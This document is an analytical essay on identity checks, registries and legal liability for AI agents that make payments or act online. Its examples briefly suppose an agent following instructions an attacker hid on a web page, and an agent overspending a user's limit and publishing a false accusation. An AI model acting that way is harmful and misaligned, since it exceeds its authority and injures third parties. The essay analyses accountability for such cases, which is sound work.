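Verification is the hardest duty to transfer. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority delegated to it. A bank that checks one of these learns little about the others. For example, it may confirm that a process is running on an approved computer but miss that someone has changed the agent's instructions since the bank assessed it. A customer's fingerprint stays the same when the customer changes their mind, but an agent has no equally stable feature that would help a bank predict its behaviour.

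Banks also need to rebuild their monitoring. Gorelov imagines a customer who tells an assistant to check her account every day and move anything above $2,000 into savings. Systems that look for unusual human behaviour might flag these harmless transfers. If the bank loosened the rules to allow them, a thief's automated transfers could get through too.

KYC also relies on the threat of punishment. Someone who gives a bank a forged passport risks prosecution, but an agent that gives false details has no legal standing and can't go to prison. KYA without a reliable check on the principal therefore lacks much of what makes KYC effective.

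Companies do not yet agree on what KYA should include. The payments company Skyfire has proposed a token with separate fields for the human's identity and the platform that runs the agent. The proposal's introduction treats identifying the human as more important than identifying the platform. Otsuka and colleagues found that the products now on sale use incompatible credentials and differ in whom they trust, so a check by one company may be useless at another.

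### China's payment convention

On 24 August 2026, the Payment and Clearing Association of China issued a convention on payments by AI agents. Caixin's *China Pioneers ‘Know Your Agent’ Rules for AI Payments* (2026) describes it as the country's first industry guidelines on the subject. The association's members include commercial banks, clearing system operators and all the major licensed payment companies, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Payment, Clearing Association Issues Pact to Prevent Risks From Agentic Payments* (2026). China's central bank supervises the association and guided the drafting.

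Agent payments were already common by then. Alipay announced in May that it had completed 300 million of them, according to *如何给AI支付立规矩？* (吴, 2026), a report for the newspaper People's Daily.

张 (2026) gives the fullest account of the duties in *严防越权支付行为，探索建立KYA机制！智能体支付应用自律公约正式出台*. Members should rigorously verify the user's identity and intention to pay, sign an agreement with the user that sets out what the agent may do and who is liable, and cap transactions so that the agent can't overspend. They should also explore grading agents as high, medium or low risk, paying attention to where the model came from, how the agent identifies itself, what it may do and how it behaves.

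The convention also says members should explore keeping a tamper-proof record of the user's authorisation, the model's decision, the payment instruction and the risk controls. An investigator could use this record to tell whether a user approved a bad purchase or the agent exceeded its instructions.

The payment provider takes primary responsibility for the security of the user's account and money, so a user who loses money can complain to a licensed company, whoever built the agent. The convention also requires a member to verify the user and sign an agreement with them. In practice, this means a user must claim an agent before a member can handle its payments.

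The convention is an industry agreement and doesn't have the force of law. *中国支付清算协会发布《智能体支付应用自律公约》* (吴, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, describes it as a flexible form of self-regulation. Yicai Global reports that members must build a KYA mechanism, but the Chinese reports say only that they must "explore" building one, which a member could do with a pilot project. Still, members have good reason to take the central bank's guidance seriously, because it also regulates them.

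The firmest duty is to notify the association and complete an assessment before launching an application. According to Xinhua, this applies when agents initiate payments themselves. It may cover few applications so far, because most agents still only assist with payments, according to an analyst quoted by Yicai Global. Caixin's *AI Agent Payment Risks Catch PBOC’s Eye* (2026) reported four days after the convention was released that the central bank was urging the industry to agree on unified standards.

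### Visa's registry of agents

Visa's scheme checks the company behind the agent and relies on a bank to know the cardholder. According to Visa's developer documentation, a company must meet certification, compliance and security requirements to become an approved participant in Visa Intelligent Commerce, the card network's programme for shopping agents, before its agent can make live payments. The company also enters its agent in the Visa Agent Registry Service, so that Visa can check the agent's signature when it requests payment credentials.

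The agent also signs its requests to shops. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that the signatures let merchants distinguish agents that Visa has approved from malicious bots. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, a merchant, or the company that delivers its web pages, checks the signature against Visa's registry.

This division of work is sensible for purchases. Visa can hold the developer to its rules, and the card can be traced to a bank that has usually checked its customer's identity. A buyer who gets the wrong goods can dispute the charge without knowing anything about agent identity.

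It helps less with other kinds of harm. If someone uses an approved agent to harass a shop's staff, the signature identifies the product but may not identify the user, and the shop would have to get the name from the agent provider or the bank. Visa also accepts eligible prepaid cards, and issuers sell some prepaid cards with weaker identity checks than they require for a bank account. "Visa-approved" therefore describes the agent, and merchants should not treat it as proof that anyone has checked the user's identity documents.

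Like Visa, Mastercard requires agents to register and pass verification before they can pay. In September 2026, Ant International (2026) announced that it was working with Visa and Mastercard on shared KYA principles, under which each network would keep its own verification process and make its own decisions. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for payment cards, says it may include KYA in future publications. For now, merchants that accept several networks will probably have to work with several definitions of a trusted agent.

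### Proving that a human exists without naming them

Some services don't need the name of the person behind an agent. A service that offers ten free searches per person only has to check that 500 agents don't all belong to the same person. Self Agent ID and AgentKit, from the identity project World, can establish this while keeping the person anonymous.

They differ mainly in their evidence. With Self Agent ID, the user's phone reads the chip in a passport or identity card. World uses a device called an Orb, which photographs a person's eyes and checks that the same irises haven't enrolled before. In both cases, the user then produces a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Here the statement is roughly "I hold a valid enrolment, and this is my code for this purpose." In simplified form:

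```
code = H(secret, purpose)

H        a function that is easy to compute and impractical to reverse
secret   a value tied to the person's enrolment
purpose  the service or action that the code is for

accept a new agent only if
    fewer than k agents already use the same code
```

The same secret and purpose always give the same code, so a person can't get around the limit by creating more agents. If the limit *k* is three, the fourth agent fails. A different purpose gives a different code, which makes it harder for services to link their records about a user. In AgentKit, the user links the agent's wallet to their World enrolment, so a website can count usage per human instead of per wallet.

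This would fix a weakness in the limits WorkOS recommends for anonymous registration, since an attacker can rent more network addresses far more easily than they can get another iris or passport. Bans would also last longer, because a service that blocks the code blocks that person's current agents and any replacements they register for the same purpose.

The injured party still has nobody to sue, because the code doesn't contain a name or an address and the service can't trace it back to the passport. Of the five tests, these schemes help most with stopping an agent at one service. They also allow partial attribution by grouping one person's agents together, but they do almost nothing for identification, contact or redress. A registry that issued pseudonymous identifiers and kept the names on file in case they were needed would avoid this problem, with some loss of privacy. A service could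 also require a deposit and compensate victims from it, though $50 would cover little of the loss from a serious fraud.

The one-person limit also has gaps. A dual national with two passports could count as two people in a scheme based on documents. Someone could also pay strangers to enrol and then use their proofs. Each proof would correctly show that a unique human had enrolled, but that human might know nothing about the agent.

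### When the checkers compete for customers

Criminals have long used companies in the same way, hiding from the authorities behind a legal entity or a person paid to lend their name. Under international standards, firms that set up companies are supposed to find out who their clients are. In *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether these firms do so.

The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to form a company while keeping their identities confidential. They sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries, and recorded whether each firm replied and what identification it asked for. They randomly varied the emails. In the baseline version, the client came from a wealthy country with little corruption. Other versions hinted at corruption or terrorist financing, mentioned the international rules, or offered extra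 money for confidentiality.

In 48% of the replies, the firm didn't ask for proper identification, and in 22% it didn't ask for any identity documents. A client who can approach several firms needs to find only one that is careless. If each reply had an independent 22% chance of coming from a firm that asked for no documents, a client with five replies would have about a 71% chance of finding at least one such firm.

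Telling firms about the rules didn't make them more likely to comply. Offering to pay extra made them considerably less likely to ask for documents. Firms in tax havens complied more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. One plausible reason is that, after years of foreign pressure, several havens license and inspect these firms, while most US states do not.

The researchers in the experiment didn't go on to form the companies, so some firms might have asked for documents later. The fieldwork is also more than a decade old. Some countries have since tightened their rules, but in 2025 the US Treasury exempted domestic companies from a new duty to report their beneficial owners.

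Agent providers, identity companies and registries have a similar conflict of interest, because they earn money from the users they accept and may lose those who dislike paperwork. If a service accepts 30 agent providers, its identity checks are only as strict as those of the laxest provider, because dishonest users will go there. This is a good reason to be sceptical of KYA rules that only require intermediaries to "know" their agents. China's convention at least makes the payment provider responsible for the user's money, and a bank that has to cover losses has a reason to check identities carefully.

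Regulators and card networks could also copy the experiment. They could have testers apply with weak or false documents, publish the results, and remove providers that keep failing. This would cost much less than checking every user a second time.

### Whether to extend the checks

Hadfield and colleagues consider expanding know-your-customer (KYC) checks across the economy to stop rogue agents from accumulating money. They object that the requirements would be onerous and hard to implement effectively or uniformly. As a starting point, they would prefer AI companies to train their agents to use only regulated currencies, or to refuse to deal in cryptocurrency without explicit human instruction. They also worry that if payment systems restrict agents too tightly, agents will move to less regulated systems.

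The objection is strong against a universal duty to check identity. A small software company can't run a compliance department like a bank's, and every new store of passport scans is another target for thieves. People without standard documents would lose access to agents first. *Global Shell Games* supports the point about uneven enforcement, since the firms in that experiment were already subject to common international standards.

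The objection is much weaker if services require strict checks only for risky actions. Hadfield and colleagues favour this approach for agent IDs and compare it to the rules for humans, who need identification to open a bank account but not to pay cash. An agent might likewise have to provide more information before opening a bank account, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials. Most agents never do any of these things, so their users would rarely notice the checks.

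It is hard to decide which actions are risky. A harmless-looking web page may be a fake shop, and trivial $20 purchases add up to $200,000 if agents make 10,000 of them. If the service looks at each action separately, an attacker can stay below every threshold by splitting the work among many agents. Anonymous proof of a unique human could help, because a service could add up what one person's agents do without knowing who the person is. It could then ask for a name only when the total passes a limit, which seems better than checking everyone's passport or not checking passports at all.

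### The same check before provisioning and at the claim

The timing of an identity check affects what it can accomplish, even though a passport proves as much about its holder after an agent has acted as before. Someone who fails the check before provisioning gets no credential for the agent, but if the check happens only when someone claims the agent, it may already have done harm, and the service has only a failed application to show an investigator.

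People also behave differently once they know what the agent has done. Before provisioning, honest users and fraudsters both have to pass the check to get anything. When the check happens at the claim, the owner of a useful website has a reason to show a passport, but the owner of a fake shop can let the account expire. A stricter check at the claim would make the names on record more reliable but would probably leave more agents unclaimed. It would work best where an unclaimed agent can do very little, so that a fraudster would lose something by walking away.

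A thorough check, such as tracing a company's beneficial owners, might take days, which is too long if the service deletes unclaimed accounts after an hour. A passport check can't detect a claim obtained by phishing, because the victim's passport is genuine.

One advantage of the claim is that the service can look at the agent's history and choose a check to match. If the agent has only published a test page, an email address may be enough. If it has collected payments, the service can ask for a passport and freeze the money until the claimant provides one.

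US banks normally have to collect a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account, but may finish verifying them within a reasonable time afterwards. The bank's procedures must set out what the customer can do in the meantime. A service for agents could likewise take the user's details first and let the agent work under tight limits while it checks them. The user might give false details, but the service would have something to check from the start, unlike with anonymous registration.

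## Proposals for agent IDs and public registries

The name obtained in an identity check stays in the records of whoever did the check. Someone harmed by an agent usually knows only what the agent did, and agent IDs could give them a way to find the name. An agent ID is an identifier that others can look up or verify and that leads to information about the agent and sometimes its principal.

### An ID for each running copy

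In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) made an early case for agent IDs. They proposed attaching each ID to an instance of an AI system, which for a chatbot is roughly one user's chat session. Two chats with the same model would therefore have different IDs, even if the same person started both. They chose this level because instances of the same system can behave differently as a result of user instructions, an attacker's interference or a malfunction.

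The ID consists of an identifier, which is a unique string, and attributes, which can be any information about the instance. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest three attributes: the system's documentation, a database of incidents involving the system, and links to the instances that created this one or that it created. They would add the user's name only in high-stakes settings, such as when a company's AI system controls critical infrastructure, and they think that perhaps only government authorities should see it.

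The agent provider can issue the ID without first linking it to a person. The provider may still keep a database that links each ID to a user's account, so an investigator who wanted a name would have to get it from the provider.

This kind of ID helps most with stopping an agent. If an agent malfunctions and floods several discussion forums with spam, each forum can revoke its own credential, but the agent can move on to other sites. If the agent presents the same ID everywhere, the forums can all report the agent to the provider, which can shut it down. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the provider might not respond.

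They also suggest that IDs may add little to an investigation. In one of their scenarios, a user's agent creates other agents at several providers and has them make scam phone calls. The telephone company records an ID with each call, and the police follow the links between IDs back to the first agent and its user. But the police might also find them by tracing network addresses, so the IDs might only save time.

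An agent's user gains little from showing an ID voluntarily, so others have to supply the incentive. Governments could require banks to obtain IDs for large transactions. Services could limit how fast agents without IDs can make requests, or let agents with IDs skip the tests that keep software out. Large companies could refuse to deal with agents that have no ID. Chan and colleagues compare this to HTTPS, the standard for secure web connections, which became normal without central enforcement, partly because browsers warned people about sites that lacked it. The comparison works best for honest users, since a scammer would look for services that don't ask for an ID.

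They list several other limits:

- An attacker who uses someone else's ID could get an innocent person accused, and that person might lack the money or expertise to show that the ID system had failed.
- People can lend their IDs, or use an ID to obtain something and pass it on, as adults do when they buy alcohol for minors.
- People who run agents on their own computers have no provider to issue IDs. Without a simple way to get one, they could lose access to services.
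- The attached information can be out of date. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of its GPT-4 model without updating the document that described it.

For these reasons, Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, in which services continue to admit agents without IDs. They also say that an ID should not be the only evidence in an investigation.

### A number plate for agents

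Hadfield and colleagues describe a design from a workshop on 8 and 9 August 2026, which brought together 25 people from universities, AI companies, industry, and standards and regulatory bodies. In this design, an agent registers with a third-party registry and ties itself to a principal, who must be a legal person. The agent then receives a pairwise pseudonymous identifier (PPID), which doesn't reveal the principal. In existing login systems, "pairwise" means that each service gets a different identifier for the same user, so two services can't match their records by comparing identifiers.

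The agent also files a profile with a registry. The standard contents would be:

- a "bill of materials", which lists the AI models behind the agent, the evaluations they have been through, and the agent provider
- the identity of the principal
- the scope of the agent's authority, and who granted it
- other details that matter in a particular industry, such as what the agent is trying to achieve

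Each service decides how much to check. It can ignore identity, confirm only that the PPID exists, or, with the agent's permission, ask the registry for particular parts of the profile. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive data in escrow and release it only through due process after an agent has caused harm.

The agent starts the process but gets no PPID without a principal, which is similar to the email-first version of auth.md. Hadfield and colleagues don't explain how the principal confirms the link. The registry would have to require the principal to sign in and approve the agent, and also to pass an identity check for the name to be useful in court.

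To see how tracing might work, suppose an agent books all 20 rooms of a small hotel for a weekend, then cancels too late for the hotel to find other guests.

1. When the agent made the booking, the hotel's system asked for its PPID, confirmed with the registry that it existed, and stored it with the booking.
2. The hotel's owner sends the PPID and the booking record to the registry with a complaint.
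3. The registry finds the agent's record. It can tell the owner which company provides the agent, if the profile allows this, and forward the complaint to the principal without revealing a name.
4. If the principal doesn't reply, the owner goes to court. The court orders the escrow holder to release the principal's name and the record of what the agent was allowed to do.
5. The owner demands payment from the principal. If the principal says that the agent acted without permission, the owner can check this against the record.

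The workshop design doesn't include forwarding complaints, but doing so would take little effort and would help with small losses that few people would take to court, such as a single cancelled room.

The trace works only if the hotel asked for the PPID. The design lets services ignore identity, and a hotel that did would have nothing to send to the registry. Bystanders can't read an agent's PPID as they can a car's number plate, because only the parties that deal with the agent see it. Someone who lost money to the fake shop would first have to get the identifier from the company hosting the website, which might not have asked for it either.

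Hadfield and colleagues say the design needs no new law or government body and could start with companies adopting existing and proposed standards. That would make it quicker to introduce, but nobody would have the power to require a registry to check principals properly or answer complaints.

### China's identity codes

China has published national standards for agent identity as part of GB/Z 185-2026, a series of seven documents on how agents identify themselves, find one another and work together. The Standardization Administration of China announced the series on 26 June 2026. According to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), more than 70 companies helped to write the standards. Agents from different vendors had no common way to identify themselves or describe what they could do, and the ministry wanted to fix this.

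To register an agent, a registration provider verifies it, creates an account, assigns an identity code and issues credentials, in that order. The provider can later update, suspend, reactivate or revoke the registration. Each code belongs to only one agent. Agents must authenticate each other before they interact.

In this order, a registered agent never has credentials before it has been verified. The ministry's explanation describes verifying the agent but doesn't mention any requirement to attach an accountable person before registration. It says that the codes make agents traceable, but not to whom. Elsewhere in the architecture, users start tasks and receive the results. The explanation also doesn't say who may look at a registration provider's records.

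Other Chinese rules and proposals come closer to requiring that an agent be tied to a person. The payment convention directs its members to verify the user, and in the scheme from *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, a person proves their identity before registering an agent's key. A registration provider could combine such a check with the identity code.

The documents are only guidance for now. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, written for European companies and standards bodies, reports that the Standardization Administration plans to make the identity-code standards in the series mandatory once pilot users have tested them. It warns that every agent operating in China may soon need a code. If the rules don't require the code to be linked to a person, services will more easily attribute an action to a particular agent, but victims may be no closer to finding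 someone to pay for the damage.

The standards followed a policy document the same ministry had issued on 8 May with China's internet regulator and its economic planning agency. In the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the document calls on officials to "explore" registration platforms for agents. The platforms would manage digital identities, help users search for agents, and hold information about each agent's developer, deployment and certifications. The standards supply many of the technical parts such a platform would need, including the codes, the registration procedure and a format for describing what an agent can do.

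The policy doesn't oblige anyone to build or use a platform. If someone did build one, an injured party could use the developer's details to contact the company, though the developer may not be responsible for what a user told the agent to do. The policy also divides agents by risk. In sensitive sectors, regulators would decide which uses to permit and could require filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the policy would rely mostly on self-assessment and industry rules. If registration becomes compulsory in stages, it will probably start in the sensitive sectors.

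### A registry that doesn't need a human

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), an Internet-Draft from April, proposes a system in which human operators are "accommodated but not required". Drake argues that existing identity systems assume a human or a human-run organisation, whereas some agents may have no responsible human operator. The proposed system therefore attaches the identity to hardware.

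Many computers contain a security chip with a secret key that was created during manufacture and that software can't copy. An agent uses it to enrol as follows:

1. The agent finds out what security hardware its computer has.
2. It sends evidence, such as the manufacturer's certificate for the chip, to a company called a registrar.
3. The registrar checks the evidence against a list of trusted manufacturers.
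4. The registrar asks the registry whether the chip already belongs to another identity.
5. The registrar sends a challenge that only this chip can answer, and the agent answers it.
6. The registrar records the new identity and issues credentials.

No person takes part in any of these steps. Drake modelled the organisation on the internet's domain name system, with one authority to set policy, registry operators to keep the databases, and competing registrars to deal with the agents.

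An identity is permanent, and one device can support only one identity within a given part of the registry. Someone who wants a thousand highly trusted identities there needs a thousand devices, which would cost $30,000 if a suitable security key costs $30. That would deter most spammers but not a fraudster who expects to steal more. An agent without such hardware can still register at the lowest level of trust. Drake recommends a limit of 20 such registrations an hour from one network address, four times what WorkOS suggests for anonymous agents.

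The record contains the agent's identifier, its level of trust, its registrar, its enrolment date and its hardware. The operator's email address is optional. Anyone can look up the public part, but only the agent and authorised parties, such as the police, can see the email address and the hardware details. The draft lists the email address among the details that the registry operator maintains, but its privacy section says that the registry operator doesn't hold it. Registrars must also delete their logs of issued tokens within 24 hours, which protects privacy but leaves little evidence for later investigations.

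The advantage of this system is that a bad reputation is hard to shed. A service that blocks a hardware-backed identity also blocks anything else the operator tries to enrol with the same device in that part of the registry. The system is less precise when one computer runs many agents. If ten agents share a server with one chip, they can't each have their own identity based on that chip in the same part of the registry.

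Drake also argues that hardware identities would help people in a hospital or airport identify the party responsible for a robot without relying on that party's word. The chip can identify the robot, but if the operator's email address is missing or made up, someone still has to find out who runs the robot.

The proposal has had little testing. Drake is affiliated with 1id.com, a registrar that sells optional names for agents, and the draft reports just over 20 test identities there. Drake submitted the draft as an individual proposal, and that version expired on 16 October 2026.

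### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What the ID contains | Who issues it | Who can look behind it | Whether a person must come first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | An identifier, with documentation, incidents and links to related agents | The agent provider | The provider, and perhaps authorities in high-stakes settings | No |
| Workshop design (Hadfield and colleagues) | A pseudonymous identifier, with a separate profile | A third-party registry | Services, for the parts the agent permits; others through due process | Yes |
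| GB/Z 185-2026 | An identity code, linked to an account and credentials | A registration provider | The provider; the ministry's explanation names nobody else | The ministry's explanation mentions only verification of the agent |
| Drake | An identifier, trust level and hardware record, with an optional email address | A registrar | Anyone, for the public part; the agent and authorised parties, for the rest | No |

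The workshop design would serve an injured party best, because it is the only one of the four that clearly requires a principal before the agent gets its identifier. It is also the least developed, whereas China's standards have an official process behind them and Drake's system has working software.

### Work at US agencies and the IETF

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a project on applying existing identity standards to software agents and asked for comments. Doug Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community, acknowledged in August that federal agencies don't have a shared system even for their own agents. According to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), Cossa's office planned to start testing identity tools in the autumn. These tools would help agencies control their own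 agents but wouldn't create a public registry.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) took up the question in a 90-minute session called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT) at its IETF 127 meeting, held in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November 2026. Participants were due to hear three use cases and discuss a draft charter, which would set out the scope of a future working group. The agenda excluded presentations of draft solutions. The IETF's *Birds of a Feather (BOF)* page describes sessions of this type as initial discussions, so a finished standard is probably years away.

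*Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), an IETF Internet-Draft, focuses more on records than on IDs. It would let an investigator reconstruct the whole chain from what the user wanted to what the agent did, including any delegation. These records would complement a registry. In the hotel example, the PPID leads to the principal, and an audit trail would show whether the principal asked for 20 rooms or the agent misread a request for two.

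Flanagan reports that two other groups at the same meeting discussed whether OAuth client identifiers refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. Chan and colleagues had chosen the running copy two years earlier, but the people who maintain the login standards haven't settled the question.

### Linking a person's activities across services

Privacy is the most common objection to agent IDs. Flanagan worries that services could link a person's activities across different parts of their life, using identifiers or other information that agents exchange to establish trust. Websites and data brokers already do this with browsing, but an agent can reveal more. Browsing records might show that someone visited several airline sites, while an agent's instructions might show that they need a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview they are hiding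 from their employer.

Pairwise identifiers address part of this concern. If the airline and the recruiter see different identifiers for the same agent, they can't match their records by identifier. They could still match an email address or a payment card, or notice that two requests came seconds apart. The registry might also learn too much, since a service that contacts it to check an identifier reveals where the agent has been. A registry could avoid this by giving agents signed statements that services can check without contacting it.

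The objection applies more strongly to Drake's system, which gives each agent a permanent identifier so that its reputation can follow it everywhere. Drake suggests that an agent could prove only its level of trust when a service doesn't need to know more, but the service would then have no identifier to look up if something went wrong.

Pairwise identifiers protect scammers as well as innocent users, because they stop services from matching their records about either. If an agent cheats ten shops under ten pairwise identifiers, each shop sees one bad customer, and only the registry can tell that all ten are the same agent. A registry that uses pairwise identifiers should therefore collect complaints and act on patterns itself, which means giving it more power as well as more data.

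### Registries as tools of state control

If a registry can be used to find the owner of a fake shop, a government can also use it to find the owner of an agent it dislikes. *Critique and Extension of the “IDs for AI Systems” proposal* argues that an ID issuer would have to know everything about an agent to confirm that it was safe, including any information it held about its user's health, travel and relationships. Governments would want to control such an issuer, and according to the essay, 93% of people live outside liberal democracies. The essay proposes requiring full IDs only for business and government agents. A personal agent would show a user ID and perhaps its model version, and authorities would need a court order to get personal data.

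Part of this criticism rests on a misreading of the paper. Chan and colleagues propose that agent providers issue IDs, and they don't make IDs conditional on a safety check. A registry that records only a principal and an identifier doesn't need access to the agent's instructions.

The concern about governments remains even after the correction. Chan and colleagues themselves warn that an overreaching government could force providers to reveal who is using particular systems. The essay and the workshop design rely on much the same safeguard, legal process, which protects people only where courts are independent. Where they are not, officials can demand the names held in escrow whenever they like. Under China's policy document, agents should also comply with "mainstream societal values", so officials there could use the power to suspend an agent for purposes other than preventing fraud.

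Exempting personal agents from ID requirements would protect many people, but it would leave a large gap, because an individual's agent can run a fake shop and a fraudster would describe a business agent as a personal one. Requiring IDs only for risky actions, such as selling goods to strangers, would protect most personal use without leaving this gap.

A registry could also record only which bank or identity company checked the principal, and leave the principal's name with that organisation. A thief who copied the registry would then get no names. A government with power over both the registry and that organisation could still combine their records, so people who live under such a government have good reason to oppose any registry that covers personal agents.

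### Identity and intent

Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, correctly objects that the web's new identity layer will let a site identify its visitors but not determine whether to admit them. A registered agent with a respectable owner might be following instructions that an attacker hid on a web page, or its owner might be attempting fraud for the first time.

The workshop design lets an agent's profile include its intent, but a dishonest principal can enter anything there. The authorisation field is more useful because a service can refuse a request that exceeds the agent's authorisation, as it can with a delegation token, without guessing the motive. Chan and colleagues suggest including a history of incidents, which can warn a service about known problems but doesn't help with a new agent.

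IDs can also deter deliberate harm, because someone who expects a victim to trace them has a reason to behave. They don't deter a person using a stolen ID or the owner of a hijacked agent, who never intended any harm. Services therefore need precautions that work whoever is behind the agent. A deposit on the 20 rooms would have covered some of the hotel's loss even if nobody found the principal.

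## Who is legally liable before and after an agent is claimed

A deposit may cover part of a loss. To recover the rest, the injured party has to show that somebody is legally liable. Finding a name in a registry isn't enough, because there must also be a legal reason why that person should pay. Under US federal law, a certificate of aircraft registration isn't even evidence of ownership when ownership is in dispute.

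### What makes a person liable

The simplest reason to hold a person liable for an agent's act is that they authorised it. Someone who tells an agent to order 20 desks owes the price, just as if they had placed the order themselves. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two programs can form a contract even if no human looked at the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act also recognises such contracts, but only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. A seller who deals with an unclaimed agent may therefore be unable to prove whose order it is.

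A person can also be liable for an act they never authorised if they were careless in setting up or supervising the agent. In California, people are responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care in managing their property, according to *AB 316 (Krell)*, the state Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on AI. An owner who gives an agent a credit card with no limit, or ignores warnings about its abusive messages, might fall below that standard. The victim has to prove that the owner was careless and that this led to the harm, which is difficult without the owner's logs.

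Legislators can also make the owner liable, whoever was in control. In New York, a car's owner is liable for the negligence of anyone who drives it with permission. In Britain, an aircraft's owner pays for damage it causes on the ground, and the victim doesn't have to prove negligence. If someone hires the aircraft without a crew for more than 14 days, the hirer pays instead. The registered keeper of a British car must also tell the police, when asked, who was driving at the time of an offence.

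An agent registry could carry similar duties, but only if legislators created them or people accepted them by contract. The duty to name the driver may be the best one to copy, because it places little burden on an honest owner and would help when several people share an agent.

Strict liability for registered owners would need exceptions. A New York car owner isn't liable for a thief's driving, and someone whom an attacker tricked into claiming an agent deserves the same protection. Agent providers would probably ask for an exception too. In 2005, the US Congress exempted car-rental companies from liability for their customers' driving unless the companies themselves were negligent or committed a crime.

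### An agent acts on Monday and someone claims it on Tuesday

Suppose a baker asks an agent to bring in customers. On Monday, the agent opens an account with an advertising company, spends $3,000 on credit, and publishes a post that falsely accuses a nearby café of poisoning people.

If the baker logged in and provisioned the agent first, she owes the $3,000 as long as she allowed the spending. If the agent exceeded a limit she set, her liability depends on whether the advertising company could see that limit. A company that had read a delegation token with a $500 limit couldn't reasonably say it believed the agent was authorized to spend $3,000. If the baker had mentioned the limit only in her private instructions to the agent, she would probably owe the full amount.

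Liability for the post is harder to determine. Under US defamation law, a private person such as the café's owner generally has to show that whoever published the falsehood was at least negligent. The baker is liable if she told the agent to make the accusation. If she only asked for more customers, the café's owner has to argue that she should have reviewed the posts, or that she knew the agent tended to make things up.

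Suppose the agent registered itself and the baker claims it on Tuesday. Her liability for Monday is almost the same, because it depends on what she told the agent and how carefully she supervised it. When a human agent buys something with the authority of a buyer the seller has never heard of, the contract still binds that buyer, and a court could apply the same principle to the baker. The claim mainly changes the evidence, because the advertising company and the café have nobody to send a letter to until Tuesday, when they may be able to get a name.

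The claim also gives the baker control of the post. Under an old rule of US tort law, someone who knowingly and unreasonably leaves defamatory material on property they control can be liable for its continued publication. A court might extend this rule to a web page, so anyone who claims an agent should read what it has published.

A stranger might instead find the claim link and take over the account. The stranger gave the agent no instructions on Monday, so they owe nothing for what it did that day unless they agree to pay. The advertising company could require anyone who claims the account to accept the account's debts. This would protect the advertising company but not the café, which is not a party to that agreement.

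| | The baker logged in first | The baker claims the agent on Tuesday | A stranger claims the agent on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| The $3,000 debt | The baker, if she authorised it or appeared to | The baker, on the same grounds, once the company learns her name | The baker, if anyone can find her; the stranger only by agreement |
| Monday's post | The baker, if she ordered it or was negligent | The baker, on the same grounds | The baker, on the same grounds |
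| Leaving the post online | The baker, once she knows about it | The baker, once she knows about it | Probably the stranger, once they know about it |

### Adopting an act after the fact

The closest legal analogue to a later claim is ratification, in which a person adopts an act that someone has already done on their behalf. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of US agency law that the American Law Institute published in 2006, gives ratification the same effect as permission in advance. If a human assistant had bought the advertising without permission and the baker then approved it, she would owe the money as if she had ordered it on Monday. She could approve it in words, or by conduct that reasonably implies consent. The Restatement sets several conditions:

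- The assistant must have acted, or claimed to act, on the baker's behalf.
- The baker must have existed at the time of the purchase and have legal capacity when she approves it.
- She must know the material facts. If she doesn't, and doesn't realise that she doesn't, the ratification doesn't bind her.
- She must accept the whole transaction. She can't keep the adverts and refuse the bill.
- She must approve it in time. For example, she can't hold the advertising company to the deal after it has withdrawn.

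The main obstacle to ratification is that, under auth.md, a user can sign in, type the code and become the owner without learning what the agent has done. Someone who has never heard of a post the agent published hasn't ratified it. But the Restatement lets a court find that someone knowingly took the risk of not having all the facts. A claimant who clicks past a notice that the agent has published 14 posts and spent $3,000 would have a weak case for denying ratification. Showing the agent's history on the claim page, which also helps to expose phishing, could therefore support ratification if the service asks the claimant to accept those earlier acts.

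The agent must also have been acting for the person who claims it. It wasn't acting for the stranger who found the link, so the stranger can't ratify Monday's purchase, although they could make a new promise to pay. In England, even the baker might be unable to ratify, because an agent that registers anonymously doesn't reveal that it is acting for someone else. The House of Lords decided in *Keighley, Maxsted & Co v Durant* (1901) that a person can't ratify an unauthorised contract if whoever made it didn't reveal that they were acting for another person.

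Like the rest of agency law, ratification assumes that a human or a company acts for the principal, and the Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. A person also ratifies one transaction at a time, whereas a claim covers an account in which an agent may have taken hundreds of actions.

The difference matters most when nobody ratifies the agent's act. A human assistant who bought adverts without authority would usually have to compensate the seller for implying that they had it. A program has no money of its own, so the seller has to seek compensation from a person.

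### Debts from before a company exists

The rules on pre-incorporation contracts deal with this problem by making a human liable from the start. In *Kelner v Baxter*, an English case from 1866, the promoters of a hotel company ordered wine before the company existed. The company later adopted the purchase and used the wine, but it collapsed without paying. The court held the promoters personally liable because the company couldn't ratify an order placed before it existed.

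The result is usually similar under US law. A new company can become liable under a promoter's contract by adopting it, but the promoter also stays liable unless the seller agrees to release the promoter.

This would be a good default for agents. If the baker started the agent and then passed the claim link to a business partner, both would owe the advertising debt until the advertising company agreed to pursue only the partner, so the baker couldn't escape the debt by finding someone poorer to claim the agent.

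The analogy is weaker where the seller knows that nobody has claimed the agent. A promoter normally deals with the seller in person, while the baker may never appear. The seller can also agree from the outset that only the future company will owe payment. A service that opens accounts for unclaimed agents has arguably accepted a similar arrangement, since it knew it had nobody's name. It is reasonable to apply that argument to the service's own unpaid bills. The rule doesn't help the café, because it covers contracts and the café never made one.

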